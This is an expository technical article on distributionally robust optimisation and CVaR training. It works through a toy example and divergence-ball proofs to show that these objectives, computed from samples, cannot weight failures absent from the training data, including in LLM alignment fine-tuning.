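# Distributionally robust training and failures absent from the training sample

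## What do training methods that focus on the worst cases minimise?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) methods choose a decision, such as the parameters of a machine-learning model, when the data distribution is uncertain. They minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set, whereas ordinary methods minimise it under a single distribution. A closely related objective is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which comes from financial risk management and measures the average loss over the worst part of a distribution. Both appeal to people who worry about rare failures that do far more harm than everyday errors. However, it is not obvious how either objective affects failures so rare that the training data contain no instance of them.

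### Training on the average

A loss function gives each example a number, which is larger when the model's output on that example is worse. Standard training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)/n. Machine-learning researchers call this empirical risk minimisation, the term used in *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on models that do well on average but badly on particular groups. "Empirical" refers to the empirical distribution, which gives each training example probability 1/n, so the average training loss is the expected loss under that distribution.

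A model can have a low average loss and still fail badly on rare examples. Suppose one model has a loss of 0 on 9,999 examples and 1,000 on the last one, while another has a loss of 0.11 on all 10,000. The averages are 0.1 and 0.11, so average-loss training would select the first model despite its extreme failure. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, point out that the law of large numbers justifies considering only averages because good and bad outcomes even out over many similar repetitions. But an early run of unacceptable losses may make it hard to continue until they do. *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond* (2023) likewise concludes that machine learning should emphasise extreme losses where safety or robustness matters, and that minimising the maximum loss within the training set is desirable where safety is the top priority.

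A toy case makes the objectives easy to compare. Five training inputs lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and a model has losses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on them. The average loss is 16/5 = 3.2. A sixth input, at position 24, could also occur but is not in the sample. The model would have a loss of 1,000 on it. Including it once would raise the average to 1,016/6, or about 169. Without it, the average is 3.2 whether the loss at position 24 is 1,000 or 0.

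### The worst distribution in a set

In its usual form a DRO problem is

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all distributions Q in a set 𝒬, of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)],

where Z is a random example and E_Q is the expectation when Z follows Q. For each candidate θ, the inner maximisation finds the distribution in 𝒬 with the highest expected loss. The outer minimisation then picks the θ for which this worst expected loss is lowest. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a long survey of the field, use the standard name for 𝒬, the ambiguity set. It is meant to hold every distribution that is consistent with what one knows about the data.

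What DRO minimises then depends on how large the ambiguity set is. An earlier review, also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019), places DRO between two older approaches. If the set contains only the true distribution, the problem becomes ordinary stochastic optimisation, which minimises an expected loss. If it contains every distribution on some range of inputs, the problem becomes robust optimisation, which guards against the worst input in that range, because the worst distribution puts all its probability there. Applied to the line from 0 to 24, robust optimisation would take account of the loss of 1,000. It would also ignore how often each input occurs, which is why Kuhn and colleagues describe it as potentially too conservative for practical use.

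Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution that matched a few summary statistics. Herbert Scarf, whom the field usually credits with the idea, worked out in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such sets include implausible ones that plentiful data would rule out. Kuhn and colleagues credit Ben-Tal and co-authors (2013) and Wang, Glynn and Ye (2016) with a construction that now dominates in machine learning, in which the set contains every distribution within a given distance (the radius) of a reference distribution (the centre). The centre is typically the empirical distribution. At radius zero, the set then contains only the empirical distribution, and the DRO problem reduces to average-loss training.

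The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives weight. In the toy case, the support of the empirical distribution is positions 0 to 4, so the sixth input, position 24, lies outside it.

### Measuring distance with an f-divergence

A radius needs a measure of distance between distributions. The f-divergences are a family of such measures that depend only on ratios of probabilities. For two distributions q and p on the same n points,

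D_f(q‖p) = Σᵢ pᵢ f(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If q equals p, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. When p is the empirical distribution, each pᵢ is 1/n and the formula becomes (1/n) Σᵢ f(n qᵢ). A divergence ball is the set of all distributions within a given f-divergence of the centre.

Two choices of f are common in the literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from f(t) = t ln t, which gives Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). The chi-square divergence comes from f(t) = (t − 1)². *Drago* (2024), a paper on faster algorithms for DRO, uses t² − 1 instead, which gives the same divergence. The two functions differ by 2t − 2, and this difference averages to 0 under p because the ratios t = qᵢ/pᵢ average to 1.

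In the toy case, putting half the weight on each of the two highest losses gives ratios of 0, 0, 0, 2.5 and 2.5. The KL divergence from the empirical distribution is then ln 2.5, about 0.92, and the chi-square divergence is (3 × 1 + 2 × 2.25)/5 = 1.5. Putting all the weight on the loss of 10 gives a KL divergence of ln 5, about 1.61, and a chi-square divergence of 4. A larger radius therefore allows more weight on the examples with the highest losses.

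For a chi-square ball of radius r, this concentration can raise the expected loss above the average by at most √(r × V), where V is the variance of the training losses. This follows from an inequality that Kuhn and colleagues prove. The five losses have an average of 3.2 and a variance of 12.56, so with r = 0.5 the worst expected loss is 3.2 + √6.28, or about 5.71. Weights of roughly 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.47 attain it. Because the bound grows with the variance, training against a chi-square ball is closely related to adding a penalty on the variance of the loss.

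### The average of the worst fraction

CVaR at tail level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the probability mass. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average. At α = 0.4 it is the average over the worst two of the five examples, whose losses are 3 and 10, so CVaR is 6.5. At α = 0.2 it includes only the worst example, so CVaR is 10.

The product αn need not be a whole number. At α = 0.3 the worst fraction covers one and a half examples, so the loss of 3 gets half weight and the average is (10 + 1.5)/1.5, or about 7.67. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, stress this splitting because a popular shortcut gets it wrong. The shortcut takes the mean of all losses at or above the value-at-risk (VaR), which is the lowest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. *On the Generalization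 and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) also starts from that definition, then gives a more general formula. The shortcut is correct for a continuous distribution. But the loss distribution of a sample of n examples consists entirely of jumps, so the shortcut can fail even when αn is whole. At α = 0.2 the VaR of the five losses is 3, and the mean of the losses at or above 3 is 6.5, while the correct value is 10.

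The more general formula goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, who wanted a practical way to choose investment portfolios with small extreme losses. For n training examples it reads

CVaR at level α = the minimum, over all numbers t, of t + (1/(αn)) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − t, 0).

The number t is a threshold, and the sum adds up the amounts by which losses exceed it. Raising t by a small step adds that step to the first term and subtracts 1/(αn) times the step for every example whose loss is above t. Raising t therefore lowers the expression as long as more than αn examples have losses above t, and the minimum is where the worst fraction α begins. In the toy case with α = 0.4, the factor 1/(αn) is 1/2. The expression equals 8 at t = 0 and 7 at t = 1, stays at 6.5 for every t from 2 to 3, and rises to 10 at t = 10. Its minimum is 6.5, the same value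 that direct averaging gave.

One can train the model by minimising over θ and t together, without first working out which examples belong to the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that this joint minimisation yields the lowest CVaR, and that the problem stays convex if the loss is convex in θ. Deo and Murthy observe that most terms of the sum are zero near the best threshold, so only a small share of the sample affects the result when α is small.

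### CVaR as a limit on weights

CVaR is also a DRO objective. *Just Train Twice* writes it as the largest weighted average Σᵢ qᵢℓᵢ over non-negative weights that sum to 1, where no example may weigh more than 1/(αn). *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) finds these weights by sorting the losses from highest to lowest and giving each example 1/(αn) until the weights sum to 1. With five examples and α = 0.4, the cap is 1/(0.4 × 5) = 0.5, so the two worst examples get half the weight each. At α = 0.2 the cap is 1, so the worst example gets all the weight.

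| Position | Loss | Weight in the average | Weight in the chi-square ball, r = 0.5 | Weight in CVaR, α = 0.4 | Weight in CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted loss | | 3.2 | 5.71 | 6.5 | 10 |

The weight cap and the threshold formula always agree. For any weights that respect the cap and any threshold t, the weighted loss equals t + Σᵢ qᵢ(ℓᵢ − t), because the weights sum to 1. Replacing the negative terms with zero and raising the remaining weights to 1/(αn) cannot lower this sum. The result is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression, so no permitted weighting can exceed it at any threshold. The weights from the sorting recipe reach it when t is the loss of the last example to receive weight, because every loss above t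 then carries the full 1/(αn) and the example at t adds nothing to the sum.

For a general distribution, *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) states the cap as a limit on the density ratio, so the worst distribution may give no region more than 1/α times its original probability. This makes CVaR's ambiguity set a degenerate divergence ball. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) obtains it from a function f that is 0 for ratios between 0 and 1/α and infinite for any larger ratio, with a radius of 0. Any distribution within the cap has zero divergence, and no finite radius would admit one that exceeds it.

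The cap also gives α a practical meaning. Suppose the data contain unlabelled groups, the smallest of which makes up a tenth of the examples. CVaR at α = 0.1 is at least as high as the average loss on any of those groups, because it is the highest average loss on any tenth of the examples. *Just Train Twice* gives this as the motive for CVaR training, though its experiments treat α as a setting to tune. The method can also be used on larger problems. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) developed algorithms for CVaR and chi-square sets and ran them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on the photographs of ImageNet. The algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that go through the whole training set at every step.

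The notation is easy to misread because papers use the same symbols for different quantities. In much of the finance literature, α is the confidence level, which is one minus the tail fraction, so a confidence level of 0.95 corresponds to a tail fraction of 0.05. Sarykalin and colleagues use α this way, as does *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), where the cap on a scenario of probability p is therefore p/(1 − α). In *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026), CVaR tends to the ordinary mean as α goes to 0, whereas with α as the tail fraction it tends to the mean as α goes to 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for the confidence level, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and α for the loss threshold, while Deo and Murthy write β for the tail fraction.

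### The input that was never sampled

The weighted losses in the table would not change if the loss at position 24 were a million instead of 1,000. Shifting weight among the five sampled inputs can raise the objective to at most 10. A divergence ball could in principle also contain distributions that give position 24 some weight, and one per cent there would add 10 to the expected loss. But the centre gives that position probability zero, so the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ in the f-divergence has a zero in its denominator. Whether the ball contains such distributions depends on how much divergence that term contributes.

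## When can a divergence ball only reweight the examples already seen?

A ratio with a zero denominator is undefined, so the definition of an f-divergence uses a limit in that case. Suppose the centre gave position 24 a small probability ε, and another distribution gave it weight a. The term for that position would be ε f(a/ε), which equals a × f(t)/t with t = a/ε. As ε shrinks to zero, t grows without bound, so an input with zero probability under the centre adds a times the limit of f(t)/t. This limit is the growth slope of f at infinity, and it determines whether a divergence ball can contain distributions that give weight to unseen inputs.

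For KL, f(t)/t equals ln t. For the chi-square divergence, it equals (t − 1)²/t, which is close to t − 2 when t is large. Neither has an upper limit. Suppose the other distribution gives position 24 a weight of 0.01. If ε is one in ten thousand, the position adds about 0.05 to the KL divergence and 0.98 to the chi-square divergence. At one in a million the figures are 0.09 and 100, and at one in a trillion they are 0.23 and 100 million. The KL figure rises slowly, so even a small KL ball could give noticeable weight to an input whose centre probability is tiny, but both figures are infinite when ε is zero.

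### The proof

Let m be the total weight that a distribution Q puts outside the sample, so that its weights q₁, …, qₙ on the training examples sum to 1 − m. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, prove that the divergence of Q from the empirical distribution P̂ is

D_f(Q‖P̂) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(n qᵢ) + s × m,

where s is the growth slope. If s is infinite, any positive m makes s × m infinite. The sum over the training examples cannot cancel this. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f leaves every divergence between probability distributions unchanged, and Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, note that a suitable multiple makes f non-negative everywhere. The sum is then at least zero, so the divergence is infinite and Q lies outside every ball of finite radius.

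Every distribution inside such a ball must therefore have m = 0. The worst expected loss is the largest value of Σᵢ qᵢℓᵢ over the permitted weights on the n training examples, so it depends only on the losses on those examples. Kuhn and colleagues state that, for general centres, when f grows faster than linearly, any distribution with a finite divergence from the centre must give zero probability to every event that has zero probability under the centre. This is called absolute continuity.

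Even with a larger radius, the ball contains only reweightings of the examples already seen. The KL divergence of any weighting of n examples is at most ln n, and its chi-square divergence is at most n − 1. Putting all the weight on one example reaches both limits. In the toy case the limits are 1.61 and 4, and the worst expected loss stays at 10 at any larger radius.

The same rule applies to CVaR, because its f is infinite for ratios above 1/α and so its growth slope is infinite too. Love and Bayraksan explain this with the threshold formula, which averages the excess losses under the centre and so has no term for an input with centre probability zero.

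When inputs vary continuously and the true distribution has a smooth density, it gives probability zero to the n points in the sample. All of its mass therefore lies outside the sample, and its KL divergence from the empirical distribution is infinite. As a result, no KL ball of any finite radius around the empirical distribution contains the true distribution.

### The dual formula and the gradient

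Solvers often avoid searching over distributions and instead solve an equivalent minimisation over two numbers, which optimisation theory calls the dual problem. For a ball of radius r around the empirical distribution, the formula that Love and Bayraksan use becomes

worst expected loss = the minimum, over λ ≥ 0 and μ, of μ + rλ + (λ/n) Σᵢ f*((ℓᵢ − μ)/λ),

where f*(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t) over t ≥ 0. The sum has one term for each training example. The formula also carries a condition: for every input in the domain, seen or unseen, (ℓ − μ)/λ must not exceed the growth slope. An infinite slope makes this condition empty, so the n observed losses are the only losses left in the problem.

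For KL, f*(u) = eᵘ − 1. Solving for the best μ leaves

the minimum, over λ > 0, of λr + λ ln((1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)).

At a radius of about 0.34, the best λ in the toy case is 5 and the worst expected loss is about 6.47, regardless of the loss at position 24.

The gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, has the same limitation. Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, train networks to outline brain tumours in scans. They use a penalty instead of a radius, maximising the weighted loss minus 1/β times the divergence. For KL, the maximum equals (1/β) ln((1/n) Σᵢ exp(βℓᵢ)). Differentiating this with respect to the parameters gives

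Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(βℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βℓⱼ).

Each training step therefore follows a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients. With β = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 5, the weights in the toy case are 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.57. Fidon and colleagues prove that the gradient has this form for every f-divergence whose f is smooth and strongly convex. Their algorithm draws training examples with probabilities close to their weights, then takes ordinary gradient steps. A step may still change the loss at position 24, because the same parameters produce the model's output there, but the loss at that position has no effect on the step.

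The method also works with data augmentation, which creates new inputs by randomly altering the training images. These inputs come from the alterations the developers choose to allow, not from the divergence ball.

### The same form in language-model training

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply these objectives to fine-tuning language models, to keep models following human preferences when the mix of users or prompts changes. In each round, their method draws a batch of prompts and has the current model write two responses to each. A reward function, which may be a trained model, scores the responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, its two responses and the difference between their scores. The loss is the squared error between this difference and a scaled change in the model's log-probabilities for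 the two responses.

Sahu and Wells then minimise the worst expected loss over a KL or chi-square ball, centred in practice on the empirical distribution of the batch. The KL version gives each example an importance weight, and the chi-square version finds its weights by solving for a single dual variable. Both can only shift weight among the examples in the batch. A third version uses a Wasserstein ball, which does not reduce to reweighting in this way. The model writes new responses in every round, so the sample changes during training and a harmful response that appears in a batch can affect that round's update, but a prompt that never appears in any batch does not affect any update, however badly the model would respond to it.

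Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, focus more directly on rare harm. They argue that training on average preferences hides the small share of conversations in which chatbots do serious damage. They propose replacing averages with convex risk measures, a class that includes CVaR. The general version of their loss allows a risk measure over prompts, sampled responses, groups (such as annotators or types of harm), and an opponent model's responses, but most of their analysis applies a risk measure only to the opponent's responses.

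CVaR over a finite set of training prompts would put more weight on the prompts with the highest losses but would add no new prompts. For the opponent's responses, the theory takes the risk over the opponent's whole distribution, which can include responses that no one has yet sampled, but an estimate from a finite number of responses can only reweight those responses. Both papers aim at behaviour that averages hide, but the KL, chi-square and CVaR objectives they compute from samples can only emphasise bad behaviour that the samples already contain.

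### Divergences that can reach unseen inputs

Some divergence balls can contain distributions that include unseen inputs, not just reweightings of the sample. This is possible when the f-divergence has a finite growth slope s, because an unseen input with weight a then adds only s × a to the divergence.

For planning problems with finitely many scenarios, Love and Bayraksan classify f-divergences by two kinds of behaviour. "Popping" occurs when a scenario has zero probability under the centre but positive probability under the worst distribution, which is possible when the growth slope is finite. "Suppressing" occurs when a scenario has positive probability under the centre but zero probability under the worst distribution, which is possible when f(t) stays finite as t falls to zero.

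| Divergence | f(t) | Growth slope at infinity | Can pop | Can suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t ln t − t + 1 | infinite | no | yes |
| Pearson chi-square | (t − 1)² | infinite | no | yes |
| CVaR at tail level α | 0 up to 1/α, infinite above | infinite | no | yes |
| J-divergence | (t − 1) ln t | infinite | no | no |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | ½ | yes | yes |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | yes | yes |
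| Likelihood | −ln t + t − 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Neyman chi-square | (t − 1)²/t | 1 | yes | no |

Every f in the table is nonnegative. The slopes depend on this convention, because adding c(t − 1) to f raises the slope by c without changing the divergence. A finite slope stays finite, however, so the convention does not affect whether a divergence can pop. The Neyman divergence has slope 1, because dividing (t − 1)²/t by t gives (1 − 1/t)², which tends to 1 as t grows. Kuhn and colleagues list this value, but a similar table in Blanchet and colleagues wrongly lists the slope as infinite.

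Replacing f(t) with t f(1/t) reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence and so exchanges popping and suppressing. KL can suppress but not pop, so reversed KL, the likelihood divergence, can pop but not suppress. The Pearson and Neyman divergences are also reverses of each other. J-divergence, the sum of KL and its reverse, can neither pop nor suppress.

Papers name these divergences inconsistently. Love and Bayraksan call the Neyman version "χ²-distance", the Pearson version "modified χ²-distance" and the likelihood divergence "Burg entropy". They also note that several earlier papers, including the one that introduced likelihood balls, use "KL" for the likelihood divergence. A paper's "KL ball" may therefore be able to include unseen inputs, depending on which distribution comes first in the formula.

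### Restricted and unrestricted sets

Even with a finite slope, an ambiguity set can exclude unseen inputs by definition. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the standard ball from a restricted version that contains only distributions absolutely continuous with respect to the centre. Ben-Tal and co-authors introduced this version in 2013, and much of the DRO literature uses it. When the centre is the empirical distribution, the restricted ball contains only reweightings of the training examples, whatever the divergence. KL balls already satisfy the restriction, but for total variation, Hellinger, likelihood and Neyman balls it removes every distribution that puts probability on an unseen input.

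Under total variation, restricting the set to the training examples can greatly lower the worst expected loss. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so a ball of radius 0.1 allows at most 0.1 of the probability mass to move. In the toy case, the expected loss rises most when this mass comes from position 0, where the loss is 0. In the restricted set, it can move only to another training example, and the worst of these has a loss of 10. The worst expected loss is then 3.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.2. If the domain includes position 24 and the set is unrestricted, the mass moves there instead, which gives 3.2 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 103.2.

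For a radius r below 1, both numbers follow from

(1 − r) × CVaR at tail level 1 − r + r × the highest loss,

with CVaR computed on the training examples. The restricted set uses the highest loss in the sample, while the unrestricted set uses the highest loss in the whole domain (or in the sample, if that is higher). Nothing else differs between the two cases.

The dual formula gives the same answer. For total variation the growth slope is ½, so the condition on the losses requires μ + λ/2 to be at least 1,000 once the domain includes position 24. With μ = 500 and λ = 1,000, the formula gives 500 + 100 + (3.2 − 500) = 103.2. The loss at position 24 affects the result only through the condition, because the sum still has five terms.

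Code can restrict the set unintentionally. A program that stores one weight per training example and maximises over those weights cannot put mass on anything else, so it solves the restricted problem even if the accompanying paper describes a total variation or likelihood ball.

### The cost of including unseen inputs

An f-divergence depends only on probabilities, not on how similar two inputs are. Mass outside the sample adds s × m to the divergence wherever it lies, so weight at position 5, right next to the training data, adds as much as the same weight at position 24. Moving all the outside mass to the input with the highest loss therefore leaves the divergence unchanged and cannot lower the expected loss. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for a closed and bounded domain, some worst distribution puts weight only on the n training examples and one further point, where the loss is highest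 over the whole domain. Love and Bayraksan likewise find that only the scenario with the highest loss in a finite list can pop, meaning that its probability rises from zero to a positive value.

Someone must therefore declare the domain, and the worst expected loss can depend almost entirely on that choice. If the line in the toy case ended at position 4, the worst expected loss over the unrestricted total variation ball would be 4.2. Including position 24 raises it to 103.2, and adding a position 50 with a loss of 5,000 would raise it to 503.2. The training data are the same in all three cases, so they cannot be used to determine which domain is right. If a model's losses on the domain are unbounded, its worst expected loss is infinite at every positive radius, so the objective cannot be used to compare models with unbounded losses.

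In supervised learning, the declaration must cover labels as well as inputs. If the domain allowed any label with any image, the highest loss would often come from an image that the model classifies correctly and confidently, paired with an absurd label. Avoiding this requires knowing the correct labels for images that nobody has collected. Language models raise a similar difficulty, because one needs a reliable score for responses that nobody has seen.

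Someone must also find the input with the highest loss, and find it again as training changes the model. This is easy with six scenarios and a loss for each. For a neural network that accepts arbitrary text or images, it means searching a space far too large to enumerate, where the loss can have many local peaks. If the search misses the catastrophic input, the computed objective will omit it. One could add a catastrophic input that the search does find to the training data, and the ball would then only determine how much weight it gets.

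Love and Bayraksan describe an ambiguity set, which they call "reverse" CVaR, that makes the resulting objective explicit. Every scenario must keep at least a share 1 − b of its centre probability, and the remaining mass can go to any scenario in the list. The worst expected loss is

(1 − b) × the average loss + b × the highest loss in the list.

With b = 0.1, the toy case gives 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 102.88. This mixes average-loss training with robust optimisation. Only the robust part accounts for the unseen catastrophe, so the mixture needs a well-chosen range of inputs, just as robust optimisation does.

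### How much weight can go outside the sample

The likelihood ball contains every distribution Q for which the KL divergence of the empirical distribution from Q is at most r. The empirical distribution comes first here, so the formula is

(1/n) Σᵢ ln((1/n)/qᵢ) ≤ r.

Kuhn and colleagues explain the name by noting that, when the possible inputs are discrete, the ball contains exactly those distributions that make the observed sample sufficiently likely. Exponentiating the bound on the divergence shows that the probability of drawing this sample from Q, which is the product of the qᵢ, must be at least exp(−nr) times its probability under the empirical distribution.

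A distribution can lower each qᵢ somewhat and still satisfy this condition, which frees mass for unseen inputs. Let m again be the mass outside the sample. The logarithm is concave, so the average of ln(n qᵢ) is at most the logarithm of the average of n qᵢ. That average is the sum of the qᵢ, or 1 − m. The divergence is minus the average of ln(n qᵢ), and is therefore at least −ln(1 − m). If it must not exceed r, then

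m ≤ 1 − exp(−r).

Scaling every training weight down by the same factor, to (1 − m)/n, reaches the limit. A radius of 0.105 lets about a tenth of the probability mass move outside the sample. In the toy case with position 24 in the domain, the worst expected loss at this radius is about 102.9. The formula resembles bounds on the failure rate after a series of failure-free tests, because both measure how much probability could plausibly lie on unseen outcomes, given the data.

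The same argument works for the other divergences in the table that can pop. Because f is convex, the sum over the training examples is at least f(1 − m), so m cannot exceed the largest value that satisfies f(1 − m) + s × m ≤ r. This limit is r for total variation (for radii up to 1), r − r²/4 for Hellinger (for radii up to 2) and r/(1 + r) for Neyman chi-square. At small radii all three limits are close to r, so the choice among these divergences has little effect on how much mass can leave the sample.

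Blanchet and colleagues show that once the radius r reaches f(0) + s, the worst distribution can put all its mass on the highest loss in the domain, and DRO becomes robust optimisation. This happens at a radius of 1 for total variation and 2 for Hellinger. It never happens for the likelihood and Neyman divergences, because every training example must keep some weight. When inputs are continuous, a distribution with a smooth density has all its mass outside the sample, so its divergence from the empirical distribution is exactly f(0) + s. A total variation ball therefore cannot contain a smooth true distribution until it is large enough to contain every distribution. A ball that is not restricted to the training examples can include some unseen inputs, but it may not contain the true distribution.

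### An unobserved scenario in a power-planning problem

Love and Bayraksan show popping in a small electricity generation problem. A planner decides how much capacity to build for two generators, then operates them under uncertain demand and availability. The original test problem has 1,280 possible combinations of demand and availability, from which they drew six distinct scenarios. They compared two cases. In the first, each scenario had been observed once. In the second, the most expensive scenario had not been observed, and the other five had been observed once each.

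They used the likelihood divergence and chose the radius for 95 per cent confidence using large-sample theory, which is hardly justified for samples this small. The radius was 0.9225 with six observations and 1.107 with five. When the most expensive scenario had occurred once, its probability under the worst distribution was 0.7751 and the worst expected cost was 30,714. When it had never occurred, its probability was still 0.6273 and the cost was 29,775, only about 3 per cent lower. A KL ball would have given the unobserved scenario a probability of zero.

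The unobserved scenario could receive a probability of at most 1 − exp(−1.107), or about 0.669, slightly more than the 0.6273 it gets. Reaching that limit would require equal weights on the five observed scenarios. The worst distribution instead gives two of them 0.1311 and 0.1065 and the other three between 0.04 and 0.05. This unequal split uses some of the permitted divergence, but it gives a higher expected cost overall because it shifts observed mass towards the more expensive scenarios.

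The example shows that a divergence ball can put weight on a disaster that was never observed. However, the researchers had already listed that scenario and could calculate its cost. The remaining 1,274 combinations from the original problem were not in the list, so none of them could have received any weight, whatever their cost.

Love and Bayraksan recommend divergences that can "pop" scenarios, meaning give positive probability to scenarios that had none, when the scenarios include some that experts consider important. They advise against these divergences when the scenarios come only from observations and there is little theoretical understanding of the problem. This is sensible for planning, where an invented scenario could distort a costly decision. But it limits their recommendation to people who can already describe what might go wrong, which someone worried about an unknown failure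 of a machine-learning model usually can't do.

### The role of the centre

The restriction to seen inputs comes from an infinite growth slope together with an empirical centre. Around the true distribution, a KL ball of any positive radius can raise the probability of every event whose true probability lies strictly between zero and one. Suppose position 24 has a true probability of 0.001. Raising it to δ, while scaling all other probabilities down equally, produces a KL divergence of

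δ ln(δ/0.001) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/0.999).

At a radius of 0.1, the largest permitted δ is about 0.037, so the ball contains distributions in which position 24 is about 37 times as likely as in the true distribution. That alone adds about 37 to the expected loss. CVaR at α = 0.1 around the true distribution could raise the probability to 0.01. But only about one in 200 random samples of five inputs would include position 24, and in the other samples it would not affect either objective.

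A robustness guarantee may therefore concern a different objective from the one the training algorithm minimises. Sahu and Wells define their balls around the distribution that generates the prompts and responses, then replace it with the empirical distribution of the batch. They prove that, as the batch grows, the resulting parameters approach those they would get from the true distribution. The proof assumes, among other things, that rewards are linear in known features and that the data vary enough in every direction of the feature space. Under such assumptions, the examples already seen are enough to determine the parameters that apply to all the others. A failure that follows no pattern in the rest of the data would violate these assumptions.

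Love and Bayraksan prove a related result for a radius that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations. As the data grow, their robust problem approaches ordinary minimisation of the expected cost under the true distribution. The rare scenario is then included because it has occurred in the sample, and its weight approaches its true probability.

One can also centre the ball on a distribution other than the empirical one. The abstract of *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs for Data-Driven Optimization*, a later version of their paper, mentions expert opinion and simulation as alternatives to observed data. If an expert gave position 24 a probability of 0.001, the infinite slope would no longer be an obstacle, and a KL ball of radius 0.1 could raise that probability to 0.037, as in the calculation above. But the expert would have to think of position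 24 and know the loss there. Some methods instead get new inputs from a generative model, and some of these use the reversed KL that defines the likelihood ball.

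## What happens when the tail level falls below one over the sample size?

Someone worried about a failure that occurs on one input in a million might train with CVaR at α = 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 training examples, this objective is the same as CVaR at α = 0.001, because both equal the highest training loss. The worst millionth of the sample is a small part of one example, so its average loss is the loss on that example.

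### How CVaR becomes the maximum training loss

CVaR caps the weight of each example at 1/(αn). At α = 1/n the cap reaches 1, so all the weight goes to the example with the highest loss. Lowering α further raises the cap above 1 but changes nothing, because non-negative weights that sum to 1 can never exceed 1.

The threshold formula gives the same result. Raising the threshold t lowers the formula's value as long as more than αn examples have losses above t. If αn is below 1, one such example is enough, so the value keeps falling until t reaches the highest loss. No loss exceeds t at that point, so the value is the highest loss.

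For α between 1/n and 2/n, CVaR gives the highest loss a weight of 1/(αn) and the second-highest the remaining 1 − 1/(αn). In the toy case with α = 0.25, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CVaR is 8.6. At α = 0.22, they are about 0.91 and 0.09, and CVaR is 9.36. CVaR reaches 10 at α = 0.2 and stays there for any smaller α.

Once the objective depends only on the maximum loss, a model with a loss of 10 on all five inputs scores the same as the toy model, which has that loss on only one. A single mislabelled example can also determine the whole objective, because any sensible model has a high loss on it.

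An algorithm that updates t in small steps may still behave differently at α = 10⁻⁶ and α = 0.001. While t is below the highest loss, the formula multiplies any excess over t by 1/(αn). With 1,000 examples, this factor is 1,000 at α = 10⁻⁶ and 1 at α = 0.001. The larger factor may make training less stable, but it does not change the minimum.

### The matching radii for KL and chi-square balls

Putting all the weight on one of n examples produces the largest divergences any weighting can have. That example has a ratio of n and the others have a ratio of 0, so the KL divergence is ln n and the chi-square divergence is ((n − 1)² + (n − 1))/n = n − 1.

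If one example has a higher loss than all the others, these are the smallest radii at which the worst expected loss equals the maximum training loss, because at any smaller radius some weight must stay on the other examples. If k examples tie for the highest loss, the weight can spread evenly over them, so the radii fall to ln(n/k) and n/k − 1, and CVaR reaches the maximum at α = k/n.

| Sample size n | CVaR tail level | KL radius | Chi-square radius |
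|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 2.08 | 7 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 3.47 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.82 | 999,999 |

Nguyen-Tang (2021), in *On Practical Reinforcement Learning*, gives (n − 1)/2 as the radius at which a chi-square ball contains every weighting of the sample. The radius is half of n − 1 because the divergence is defined there with a factor of ½, as it is in Levy and colleagues' paper. A radius copied from one paper into another's code can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

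Objectives with a penalty instead of a radius behave a little differently. Under the KL penalty that Fidon and colleagues use, each weight is proportional to exp(βℓᵢ), so every example keeps some weight at any finite β. The objective is still within (ln n)/β of the maximum loss, so it approaches the maximum as β grows. A chi-square penalty puts all the weight on one example when the penalty's coefficient is at most the gap between the two highest losses divided by 2n, which is 0.7 in the toy case.

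### How far the maximum can be from the true CVaR

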